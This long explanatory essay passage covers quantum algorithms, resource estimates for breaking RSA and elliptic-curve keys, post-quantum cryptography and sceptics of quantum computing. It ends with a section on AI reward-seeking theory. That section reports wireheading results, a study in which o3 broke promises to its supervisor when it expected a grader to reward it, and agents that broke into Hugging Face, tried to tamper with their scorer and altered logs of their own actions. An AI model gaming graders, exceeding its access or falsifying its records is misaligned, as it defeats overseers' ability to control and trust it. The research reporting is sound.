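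The third step imitates interference because it always rejects positions where the two entries cancel. Sampling would be very slow if x and y cancelled almost everywhere, but Tang showed that it stays efficient in this problem.

The original algorithm was not practical. Its running time grew as k¹²/ε¹², which is 10²⁴ for k = 10 and ε = 0.1, before counting other factors. Like the quantum algorithm, it assumed that the company knows a fixed fraction of all its users' preferences, which Tang called impractical. But the algorithm still showed that the quantum speedup was at most polynomial.

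### Which speedups survived

Other researchers soon did the same for more problems, including principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a table. Such work is called dequantization. Kerenidis and Prakash's algorithm is still correct and faster than its classical counterparts, but they were wrong to suggest that any classical algorithm would need time at least proportional to the size of the input. Tang proposed a fairer test for later claims of quantum speedup, in which the classical algorithm may sample from any data that the quantum algorithm receives as prepared states.

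HHL's exponential speedup for sparse matrices has survived, and there is a good reason to expect it to last. Harrow and colleagues showed that solving such equations is as hard as simulating any quantum computer. Given a circuit with T gates, they define a unitary matrix U that advances a clock by one step and applies the next gate. They then set A = I − e^(−1/T)U, where I is the identity matrix. Its inverse is the sum

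I + e^(−1/T)U + e^(−2/T)U² + …

The solution to the linear system is therefore a superposition of all stages of the computation, much like Kitaev's history state. The clock keeps running for a while after the last gate, so measuring it gives a finished computation at least a tenth of the time. A classical algorithm that matched HHL on all such matrices could efficiently simulate any quantum computer.

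Dequantized algorithms don't undermine this result, because even the best of them need about ρ⁴ queries, and ρ is large for these matrices. ρ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, divided by the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. It is small when a few patterns dominate a table, but for N equations it is at least √N/κ, which is more than 10¹⁴ when N = 2¹⁰⁰ and κ = 10.

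For dense matrices stored in a memory that a quantum computer can read in superposition, the quantum algorithm needs about ρ queries. In October 2026, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues proved in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra Is Tight* that the fourth-power gap between classical and quantum query counts cannot shrink in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, discovered the main proof. The proof uses matrices with about ρ² rows, in which a fixed fraction of the entries have unknown signs. It shows that a classical algorithm needs at least about ρ⁴/log ρ queries. For ρ = 1,000, ignoring constants, a classical algorithm needs more than 100 billion queries and the quantum algorithm needs about a thousand.

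According to several analyses that Chakrabarti and colleagues cite, error correction slows quantum computers so much that a quadratic speedup will probably not be useful on early machines. A fourth-power speedup might be, but neither query count includes the work of loading the data into memory.

### How many qubits it takes to factor

Shor's polynomial-time theorem does not determine how large the machine has to be. The size depends on the error rate, the error-correcting code and the details of the arithmetic. The usual test case is factoring a 2,048-bit number of the kind used in RSA, a widely used public-key method.

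Error correction takes up most of the resources. The surface code, the standard choice for superconducting chips, spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over a square patch of physical qubits and repeatedly checks neighbouring qubits for signs of errors. Factoring takes billions of gates, so logical errors must be extremely rare. If one physical gate in a thousand fails, each patch needs more than a thousand qubits.

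Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, assumed that error rate, a flat grid where each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, error checks that take one microsecond per round, and a control system that reacts within ten microseconds. Their formulas give about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates for factoring a 2,048-bit number. Their figure for qubits multiplied by running time was about a hundred times smaller than in comparable earlier estimates.

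Craig Gidney kept the same hardware assumptions in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) and estimated that the calculation would take up to a week. Much of the saving came from arithmetic that Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher published in 2024. Instead of storing a 2,048-bit intermediate result, the computer works with its remainders after division by small primes. For example, 52 is the only number from 0 to 104 that leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. The computer handles one prime at a time and keeps only an approximate running total. It therefore needs only 1,399 logical qubits, fewer than the 2,048 bits in the number being factored, but it also needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. Gidney also packed idle logical qubits more densely and prepared the special states that Toffoli gates consume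 in a way that needs fewer resources.

Two estimates from March 2026 concern elliptic-curve cryptography, another public-key method that Shor's algorithm breaks, with much shorter keys, typically 256 bits. Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break such a key in minutes. They withheld the circuit but published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that the circuit exists without seeing it.

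The other estimate, from Caltech and the company Oratomic, assumed a computer whose qubits are individual atoms. Lasers can move the atoms so that distant qubits interact, which allows codes that store many logical qubits in one block. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) puts the minimum at 10,000 physical qubits for keys of the sizes in use. With 26,000, breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key might take a few days, and factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take ten to a hundred times as long.

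| Date | Hardware | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting grid | 2,048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Superconducting grid | 2,048-bit RSA | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | Superconducting qubits | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| March 2026 | Movable atoms | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | A few days |

Fitting so many atoms into one device may be difficult. In *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, Xue and Covey (2026) found that linking smaller modules would add only about 10% to the factoring time. Their design assumes measurements that take a millisecond and links that create 100,000 entangled pairs per second.

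Each of these figures applies to one particular design, and nobody has proved that a better design can't use fewer resources. The twentyfold drop between 2019 and 2025 didn't depend on assuming better hardware. The estimates could also rise if their assumptions prove too optimistic, and the smallest ones rely on the most demanding assumptions about machines that don't yet exist. By March 2026 experimenters had trapped more than 6,000 atomic qubits in one array, but had computed with only hundreds. None of these changes affected Shor's theorem or the period-finding method behind it.

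### Deadlines for new public keys

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a large enough quantum computer exists. Organisations therefore have to finish replacing public-key methods well before such a machine arrives. Suppose an organisation switches at the end of 2030, and a message it sent just before the switch must stay secret for ten years. That message is safe only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2041. Digital signatures are less urgent, because a forger needs the machine at the time of the forgery.

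Planners have to guess when hardware will reach the required size, and each new estimate changes that size. Reducing it from 20 million qubits to one million means hardware needs over four fewer doublings to reach it. US deadlines have also moved earlier. A 2022 memorandum set a target of 2035 for the whole government. In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace key establishment in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and digital signatures by the end of 2031 (The Hacker News, 2026). National security systems follow separate rules. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 2027. Google's own target is 2029.

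### The conjecture behind the replacements

NIST's main replacements are ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rest on a version of learning with errors, the problem of solving noisy linear equations that Mahadev's protocol also relies on. A small example, in which every number is a remainder after division by 17, shows why the errors matter. The secret is s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 3. The correct equations would be 5s₁ + 3s₂ = 2 and 4s₁ + 11s₂ = 7, but the published ones have 3 and 6 on the right, so each is off by one. To eliminate s₁, a solver multiplies the first equation by 4 and the second by 5, then subtracts. This gives 8s₂ = 16, so the solver gets s₂ = 2 instead of 3, because elimination has combined the two errors of 1 into an error of 9. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns.

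Learning with errors is closely related to finding short distances in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random instances of learning with errors would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. But nobody has proved that those lattice problems are hard. In August 2026 *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* described the evidence for their hardness this way: after decades of attempts, nobody has found a quantum algorithm that meaningfully beats classical ones.

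NIST's standards also use equations with polynomial coefficients, which makes keys about ten times smaller but gives the lattices involved extra algebraic structure. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that the security proofs for these versions assume only that problems on structured lattices are hard, and that an attacker might be able to exploit the structure.

In August 2026, Daniel Simon announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but it failed, as Yilei Chen's attack had in 2024. Within weeks, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that the algorithm discards information it needs, so no repair to the analysis could make it work.

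In November, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number of polynomials of degree n, the algorithm runs in n^(O(log n)) time. This is only slightly more than polynomial, whereas researchers had expected exponential growth.

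The finding weakens the conjecture for structured lattices but doesn't break the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. Both use n = 256, for which n^(log₂ n) is only 2⁶⁴, but the exponent also includes an unstated constant and grows with the number of polynomials. CIRG estimated that an attack on even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is much worse than older attacks. By comparison, Gidney's design for breaking RSA uses about 2³³ Toffoli gates. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised users of the standards to change nothing yet, though the standards' key strengths need reassessing.

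Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. Mahadev's protocol uses the unstructured form of learning with errors, so the new algorithm doesn't affect it. CIRG also mentions recent classical attacks on structured lattices that are slightly faster than exponential. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes fully exponential time.

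NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it "remains confident" in the standards, but Otto reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether improvements will reach the key sizes in use. It recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that any one method is easy to replace. It also wants NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

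CIRG nevertheless advises against delaying the switch. Later, on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the older cryptographic methods that protect the internet today. They gave no details, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected. Three days earlier, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the US government's main cybersecurity bodies, had said that such discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

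## The extended Church–Turing thesis and the sceptics of quantum computing

Every estimate of the resources a quantum computer would need for factoring assumes that error correction will keep working as the machines grow. Some mathematicians and physicists think it won't, or that quantum mechanics itself will prove inexact first. If they are right, classical computers may be able to efficiently simulate every machine that anyone can build.

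### Two theses and a three-way conflict

The original Church–Turing thesis is about what a machine can compute with unlimited time. Quantum computers do not threaten it, because Deutsch's universal machine computes exactly the same functions as Turing's. The extended thesis adds that a classical machine, which may use random bits, can simulate any computing device efficiently. *The Tale of One-Way Functions* (Levin, 2003) adopts a stricter form without random bits, in which a Turing machine can reproduce t steps of any s-bit device in t·sᵏ steps, for some fixed k. If k were 2, simulating a million steps of a 1,000-bit device would take about a trillion steps.

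The extended thesis, standard quantum mechanics and the classical hardness of factoring cannot all be true, because a classical computer that could efficiently simulate a machine running Shor's algorithm could also factor large numbers efficiently. Aaronson recalls taking up quantum computing because he had believed the thesis. He had expected physicists to find that the universe is a string of bits changing according to simple rules, and Shor's algorithm made that belief hard to keep.

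The argument also requires that quantum mechanics allow a large, reliable quantum computer. Real qubits are noisy, so theorists rely on the threshold theorem from the 1990s, according to which arbitrarily long quantum computations are possible if the error rate per gate is below a fixed constant and errors in different places are only weakly correlated. Leonid Levin and Gerard 't Hooft doubt that the equations of quantum mechanics are exact. Mikhail Dyakonov and Gil Kalai accept the equations but doubt that any real device can meet the theorem's conditions.

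Anyone who defends the extended thesis has to explain why classical computers struggle to simulate quantum physics, as well as why quantum computers would fail. The physicist Aram Harrow, quoted in Kalai (2019), *The Argument against Quantum Computers*, points out that simulating the few quarks inside a proton is at the edge of what supercomputers can do. If the thesis is true, there is a fast method for such problems that specialists have missed for decades. Kalai (2026), in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, accepts a similar objection as fair and expects classical simulation methods to improve.

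### Levin and the hundredth decimal place

Levin compares Shor's algorithm to an earlier proof by the cryptographer Adi Shamir that factoring takes only polynomially many arithmetic operations if each one counts as a single step, however long the numbers are. Repeated squaring soon produces extremely long numbers, so researchers rejected that way of counting and kept using factoring in cryptography. Levin thinks quantum computers involve a similar cheat. In an equal superposition of 1,000 qubits, each amplitude is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, but physicists have never confirmed a law to more than about a dozen decimal places.

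Aaronson, in *Multilinear Formulas and Skepticism of Quantum Computing*, replies that a thousand coin tosses produce probabilities of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which nobody dismisses as unphysical. Amplitudes, like probabilities, evolve linearly, so an error in the whole state stays the same size under every later gate, even if it is far larger than any single amplitude. By Bernstein and Vazirani's bound, each gate in a million-gate computation needs about eight decimal places of accuracy, not 150. This answers the charge that the theory demands impossible precision, but experiments have to settle whether the equations are only approximately linear, as some sceptics suspect.

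Levin predicted that quantum computers would work with a few qubits and then stall, long before quantum factoring "starts competing with pencils". Using Shor's algorithm to factor a number too long to factor by hand would refute him. He also argued that physicists would learn little from the failure, because they could not determine what state the machine was in. The states of n qubits include about 2^(2ⁿ) that are nearly perpendicular to one another, but K atoms can form only about 2ᴷ different machines. A machine that could recognise a typical state would therefore need about 2ⁿ atoms. For 1,000 qubits, that is more atoms than the universe contains.

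Aaronson answered that nobody would need to identify the state. Showing that the machine was far from the predicted state would be enough to show that quantum mechanics is wrong. James Cronin and Val Fitch won the 1980 Nobel Prize in physics for showing that nature violates a supposed symmetry, although they offered no new theory. One simple test is to run a circuit forwards and then backwards, which should return every qubit to 0. If the test failed by more than the known noise could explain, physicists would have something new to investigate. Levin agreed that the question deserved study. He wrote that it was not clear why quantum computers must fail, and that finding the reasons might be worth more than any factoring device.

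### Which states are possible?

Aaronson's main complaint about sceptics of this kind is that they do not say where quantum mechanics stops working. He asked them for a "Sure/Shor separator", a property that every Sure state has and no Shor state has. Sure states are those that experimenters have already created, and Shor states are those that would be enough to factor, say, a 500-digit number.

It is hard to find a criterion that separates the quantum states already demonstrated, which Aaronson calls Sure states, from those needed for Shor's factoring algorithm. Tiny amplitudes fail as a criterion, because 10,000 photons polarised at 45° have joint amplitudes of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Entanglement among many particles also fails, since Aaronson counts (|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2 as a Sure state on the evidence of experiments with large molecules and superconducting currents. Combining the two does not help, because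 applying a Hadamard gate to each qubit of that same state gives an equal superposition of all strings with an even number of 1s, which has both tiny amplitudes and entanglement among all the qubits.

Aaronson offered tree states as a candidate of his own, though he didn't believe in it. A tree state can be built from single qubits in polynomially many steps, each of which adds two states or places them side by side. The state (|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2 is a tree state because it is the sum of two simple products. Using a technique developed by Ran Raz, Aaronson proved that states from certain error-correcting codes need more than polynomially many steps, even to approximate. He could prove this for the states in Shor's algorithm only by assuming a conjecture about numbers.

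Experimenters could therefore test a sceptic's proposal of tree states by preparing code states. The test would be imperfect, because the theorem describes how the number of steps grows and implies little about a code with a few dozen qubits. Aaronson also left open whether a classical computer can efficiently simulate a quantum computer that never leaves the tree states. If it can't, ruling out all other states would not save the extended thesis.

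### 't Hooft's classical world

't Hooft, a Nobel laureate in physics, proposes that a deterministic process underlies quantum mechanics. The process would operate at the Planck scale, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, and resemble a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by fixed rules. In *Quantum Gravity as a Dissipative Deterministic System*, he predicted that no quantum computer would factor a large number faster than a classical machine of the same size built from Planck-sized parts. *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2014) predicts, for example, that factoring numbers with millions of digits will be impossible unless someone finds much better classical algorithms. 't Hooft accepts that a quantum computer that could factor such numbers would falsify his theory.

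This prediction is clear, but a quantum computer that broke today's RSA keys would still be compatible with 't Hooft's theory. A single Planck-sized part performing 10⁴³ operations a second would finish the 2¹¹² steps needed to factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a billionth of a second. For a million-digit number, the standard formula for the best classical method gives about 10⁶⁶⁰ steps, too many even for his imaginary machine.

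More immediately, any classical theory has to explain how separated players can win the CHSH game more than 75% of the time. Aaronson admitted that he could not understand 't Hooft's explanation, beyond the suggestion that ordinary ideas of cause and place may fail at very small scales.

### Dyakonov and 10³⁰⁰ parameters

Dyakonov, a physicist who works on electron spin, objects on engineering grounds. A useful machine needs at least 1,000 qubits, which have about 10³⁰⁰ amplitudes, far more than there are particles in the universe. The amplitudes are continuous, and he believes that nobody could control them all. In *Prospects for quantum computing* (2014), he adds that the conditions of the threshold theorem can hold only approximately, and that nobody has listed how precisely each must hold. For example, an engineer rotating a spin by 90° needs to know how much error is permitted in the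 angle, the axis, the starting direction and the effect on neighbouring spins.

He also worries that qubits keep changing between gates. If the states 0 and 1 differ in energy, the phase between them keeps turning. An electron spin in the Earth's magnetic field turns about a million times a second. Since the rate differs slightly from qubit to qubit, he expects the whole state to become disordered.

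The number of amplitudes is a poor measure of how much engineers have to control. The joint distribution of 1,000 coins also has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, and nobody adjusts them individually. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, accepts that Dyakonov would be right about an analog machine, but notes that a modular digital design keeps control problems from multiplying in this way. Engineers have to control the gates, whose number grows only polynomially. Aaronson's *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov* treats drifting phases as one more source of noise, which error correction can handle if the drift stays small enough.

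But Dyakonov's request for a list of tolerances was reasonable. The physicist John Preskill, commenting on Aaronson's post, agreed that theorists should do more to connect the threshold theorem to realistic noise, and cited two of his own papers that had begun to do so.

In 2014 Dyakonov wrote that going from 5 qubits to 50 presented "hardly surmountable" difficulties. In *When will we have a quantum computer?* (Dyakonov, 2019), his answer was "never". A missed goal gave his view some support. In 2002 a panel of experts working for a US government agency had aimed to run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits by 2012, using about 50 physical ones. In 2019 that was still far off.

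### Kalai's two arguments from noise

The mathematician Kalai thinks noise will make quantum computers fail even if quantum mechanics is correct. One of his arguments assumes only ordinary noise. In 2014 he and Guy Kindler studied BosonSampling with a constant rate of noise. They wrote the output probabilities as a sum of polynomials and found that noise shrinks each term exponentially in its degree. The remaining low-degree terms are easy to calculate classically. With n photons, once the noise rate exceeds about 1/n, the output has almost no correlation with the ideal one.

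Kalai conjectures that the same holds for all devices with up to about 500 qubits, which he considers too small for proper error correction. He then argues that good error-correcting codes are harder to build than a device that beats classical computers at sampling, so if noisy devices can't beat classical computers at sampling, they can't produce good codes either, and engineers will never reach the conditions of the threshold theorem. Classical memory survives noise because a majority vote over many noisy bits is close to a low-degree polynomial.

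The weak step is the move from theorem to engineering, which Kalai himself calls "both a novel and a weak link". Kalai and Kindler's theorem describes what happens as devices grow while the noise rate stays fixed, but it does not determine how low that rate can go. Kalai nevertheless predicted in 2019, on the basis of this step, that gates were already close to the best possible quality and that surface codes of distance 3 and 5, which can correct one and two errors respectively, would fail. He also predicted that attempts to control random circuits accurately would break down at a small number of qubits, probably below 20. Harrow remarked that this amounted to predicting that hundreds of research teams would all stop making progress.

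The other argument dates from 2006 and concerns correlated errors. Suppose that a two-qubit gate completely scrambles both its qubits with probability t. An experimenter applies one gate to qubits 1 and 2, another to qubits 2 and 3, and then measures qubit 2. This entangles qubits 1 and 3, which have never interacted directly. In the standard noise model, qubits 1 and 3 are scrambled together only if both gates fail, which has probability t², or 0.000025 if t is 0.005. Kalai conjectures that any entangled pair is scrambled together with probability comparable to t, which in this example is about 200 times as high.

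Errors like these would tend to strike many qubits at once. Kalai considers n qubits where each is hit with probability 2t/3 and each pair is hit together with probability t/3. He proves that for large n, the chance of losing at least a quarter of the qubits in one round is at least about 2t/9. For t = 0.005, this bound is about one round in 900, no matter how large the machine is. If errors were independent, the chance of losing that many qubits would shrink exponentially with n, as error correction requires.

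Some critics object that noise cannot depend on whether two qubits are entangled. Kalai replies that the physical processes needed to entangle them cause the correlated noise. He admits that he arrived at the conjecture by looking for the kind of noise that would make error correction fail, and he doesn't think it should change anyone's mind without further evidence. It has the merit of being testable with a few qubits. Experimenters would send 16 different input states through the three-qubit procedure, reconstruct how it acts on qubits 1 and 3, and check whether joint scrambling grows like t or like t². A critic told Kalai that few laboratories would bother because they think the conjecture so unlikely, and he called this a fair assessment.

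### What the hardware has tested

Google's surface-code experiments are the most direct test of these predictions so far. In 2023 its distance-5 code performed slightly better than its distance-3 code. In 2024 the company reported a distance-7 code with 101 physical qubits and an error rate of 0.143% per cycle. Each increase of 2 in the distance roughly halved the error rate, and the stored qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit. Dyakonov had asked theorists to show how to store one qubit for 100 or 1,000 times its natural lifetime, so the 2.4-fold gain only partly meets his challenge.

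The same experiment also found correlated errors. In simpler codes that protect against only one type of error, bursts occurred about once an hour, or once every three billion cycles. Those codes involve much less entanglement, so their results do not settle Kalai's conjecture. The distance-7 result does not settle it on its own either, because an event that occurred once in 900 rounds could still go unnoticed within an error rate of 0.143%. If Kalai is right, larger codes should stop improving at about that level.

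Many companies now report how many logical qubits they have used, but these figures are hard to compare:

- Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, according to Ivezic (2026), *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*. The code has distance 2, so it can reveal an error but not correct it.
- Quantinuum and JPMorganChase used up to 12 logical qubits, made from 97 physical ones, for an optimisation algorithm. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) notes that the researchers did not establish fault tolerance for the full computation.
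- Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, describes a calculation with 70 logical qubits that no supercomputer could check in a reasonable time.

In *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, Hughes (2026) reports a record-low failure rate of one in 200,000 on Quantinuum's Helios processor. Gidney's design for factoring a 2,048-bit number needs logical gates that fail less than about once in several billion operations.

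| Sceptic | Prediction | What would refute it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin | Quantum factoring stalls before it can rival pencil and paper | Factoring a number too long for hand calculation | Not yet tested |
| 't Hooft | No factoring of numbers with millions of digits | Factoring one without a much better classical algorithm | Far from being tested |
| Dyakonov | Reaching 50 qubits is barely possible, and a useful machine never will be | Working machines of each kind | First part refuted, second part open |
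| Kalai, 2019 | Distance-3 and distance-5 surface codes fail, and control breaks down below about 20 qubits | Codes that improve with size, and accurate larger circuits | Contradicted by published experiments |
| Kalai, 2006 | Entangled pairs always suffer joint errors at a rate close to t | A rate close to t² for indirectly entangled pairs | Open |

Kalai has not accepted the verdict in the fourth row. In September 2026 he repeated that he considers computationally superior quantum computers inherently impossible. He and several colleagues have spent years examining the data from Google's 2019 sampling experiment, and he suspects that classical calculations used to calibrate the device may have influenced the results. He sees no conclusive evidence that anyone can produce 500,000 samples from random circuits with 20 qubits and 14 layers, at a fidelity above 0.2, without influence from such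 calculations. Independent access to raw data would help to settle the dispute. But his doubts about one experiment are a weak argument against the progress that several companies have made with different kinds of hardware.

Aaronson wrote in July 2026 that there are now strong candidates for a quantum advantage that others can verify. In one, Google measured how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system. In others, Google and Quantinuum simulated the two-dimensional Fermi–Hubbard model, a standard description of interacting electrons. In some cases, the best available estimates now apparently come from quantum computers. No experiment of a fixed size can strictly refute the extended thesis, because the thesis is about how running times grow, but such experiments can make it steadily less plausible.

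### Forecasts for code-breaking machines

In April 2026, Ivezic (*Aaronson Warns*, 2026) reported Aaronson's warning that hardware experts expect a quantum computer able to break deployed cryptography by around 2029. Google and IBM say they will have such machines within four years, according to The News International's *What is Q-day?* (2026). In 2018, a US National Academies panel concluded that no quantum computer would break such codes within the next decade, which a date of 2029 would not contradict. According to Dyakonov, the panel gave no opinion on the more distant future.

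Forecasts in this field have a poor record. Dyakonov observed in 2019 that optimists had been promising useful machines "in 10 years" for two decades. The new forecasts are more specific, and the fall in the number of qubits needed supports them. Still, the machines would have to go from dozens of logical qubits to more than a thousand in about three years, with far lower error rates. It is sensible to plan the replacement of vulnerable encryption around 2029, because being late would be harmful, but the date is weak evidence that the machines will arrive by then.

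### If the sceptics were right

The consequences would depend on which sceptic was right. If it was Kalai or Dyakonov, quantum mechanics would still hold, and every real device would be a noisy quantum one. The √N limit on search would still apply to every such device, since noise cannot make a machine stronger than a perfect quantum computer. Keys chosen with Grover's algorithm in mind would be longer than necessary but safe. Shor's algorithm would still be correct, but nobody could build the machine it requires.

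If the sceptics are right, physicists can learn less about nature from Kitaev's theorem on ground states. Kalai suggests that natural systems reach only states described by low-degree polynomials, and the hardness results do not apply to those states. This could help explain why so many materials settle into their ground states easily. Secret keys based on the CHSH game would be unaffected, because they need only entangled pairs.

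If quantum mechanics itself failed, even the limits would be in doubt. Aaronson asks how Levin can know that the theory replacing it would allow less computing power rather than more. In Abrams and Lloyd's nonlinear version of quantum mechanics, for example, computers could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

Some theorems would keep their full value whatever happens to quantum computing, because they are not about quantum machines. Aaronson's thesis uses quantum arguments to prove new limits on how fast classical algorithms can find a local minimum. It also gives a short quantum proof of the known result that if two problems are in PP, so is the problem of deciding whether both answers are yes. PP is the class of problems that a classical computer with random bits can answer correctly in polynomial time with probability above one half, however slightly. His work on tree states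 showed that some functions need far longer formulas if no variable may be multiplied by itself. The refutation of Connes' embedding conjecture is a result about matrices and infinite-dimensional algebras.

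## Theory about AI systems before they were built

AI safety researchers have also tried to prove results about machines that did not yet exist, and some of them cited quantum computing as a precedent. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) takes its title from a term of Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, which means working out from known physical law what a device could do before anyone can build it. The paper's examples include the study of spaceflight before Sputnik, Turing's work in the 1930s, and the algorithms and error-correction methods that theorists had been designing for quantum computers since the 1980s.

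Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to predict hazardous behaviour in broad classes of future AI systems from their mathematical form. Engineers could already test or formally verify a system, but only once they had it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard admitted that they were pushing Drexler's concept of exploratory engineering "a bit beyond" its original definition. They pushed it further than that, because the laws of physics do not determine how an AI system will choose its actions and they had to pick a model of such a system themselves.

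### An ideal agent that maximises reward

The model they picked was AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfectly rational agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The agent receives observations and a numerical reward from its environment, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, it does the following:

1. It considers every computable universe that fits its observations so far. A universe that a program of k bits can describe gets a weight of 1/2ᵏ, so one that takes 20 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.
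2. For each possible plan, it calculates the reward in each of these universes and takes the weighted average.
3. It carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard valued AIXI because it was the first general model of intelligent behaviour precise enough to prove things about. No computer can run it, since there are infinitely many universes to consider, so they relied on versions that need only finite computation. A rough approximation could play Pac-Man, but they acknowledged that some experts did not expect this approach to lead to human-level AI.

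In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau used agents of this kind to study what would happen if an agent could tamper with its own inputs. They found that several types would take control of their reward signal and neglect everything else, which researchers call "wireheading". Rats did something similar in experiments from the 1950s, when they kept pressing a lever wired to the reward circuits in their brains and stopped eating.

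Suppose an agent earns 0.7 points per step by doing its job. It could instead spend five steps earning nothing while it takes over the reward signal, and then give itself the maximum of one point per step. Over m steps, doing the job earns 0.7m points and taking over the signal earns m − 5. The takeover earns more if the agent plans at least 17 steps ahead.

Daniel Dewey similarly concluded the same year that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace those people with a more reliable source of rewards. He proposed building "value learners" instead, which start out uncertain about which goals they should pursue and treat some of their observations as evidence about this.

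In 2012 Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid wireheading if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and pursues a goal defined on its internal model of the world, rather than on a reward signal. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could cover its camera. If its goal is instead for the room in its model to be clean, covering the camera doesn't help, because the model still contains the dirt.

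These results are conditional, like many in quantum complexity theory. They apply to an agent that has reward as its only goal, can find a way to control the reward, and plans far enough ahead to benefit from doing so. Nobody knew in 2012 whether real AI systems would meet those conditions.

### Reward-seeking in trained models

The language models of 2026 are not designed to meet the first condition. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The finished model contains no instruction to maximise reward. It might have learned to do what its developers wanted, or to do whatever it predicts a grader would score highly.

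These two possibilities look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. Their team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

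1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing a fictional world. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other set, the preferences are swapped.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described only what the grader and the leaders prefer, and never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
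3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

In one task, the model could finish a coding job only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model much more sensitive to what it expected the grader to reward.

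The 87% figure is close to how often the late version broke its promise before reading any documents, so most of the difference comes from the copy that learned that honesty is rewarded. This is still worrying, because it suggests that the model's honesty depends on whether it expects a reward.

The researchers also tested neutral coding styles, such as using single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied between sets. In a separate test, the grader's preferences produced an average shift of 86 percentage points in another OpenAI model that had been trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original.

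A less controlled example came in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of them had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer and to alter the records of their own actions.

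Ring, Orseau and Dewey were broadly right. The agents put great effort into the process that produced their scores, going far outside their assigned tasks. Aaronson wrote in August 2026 that this was exactly what the "rationalists", an online community that had long warned about AI, "were ridiculed for predicting". The theorems deserve only part of the credit, because the basic argument, that a system pursuing a high score may change the score itself, needs no mathematics. The formal work identified conditions under which the argument holds and some designs to which it does not apply.

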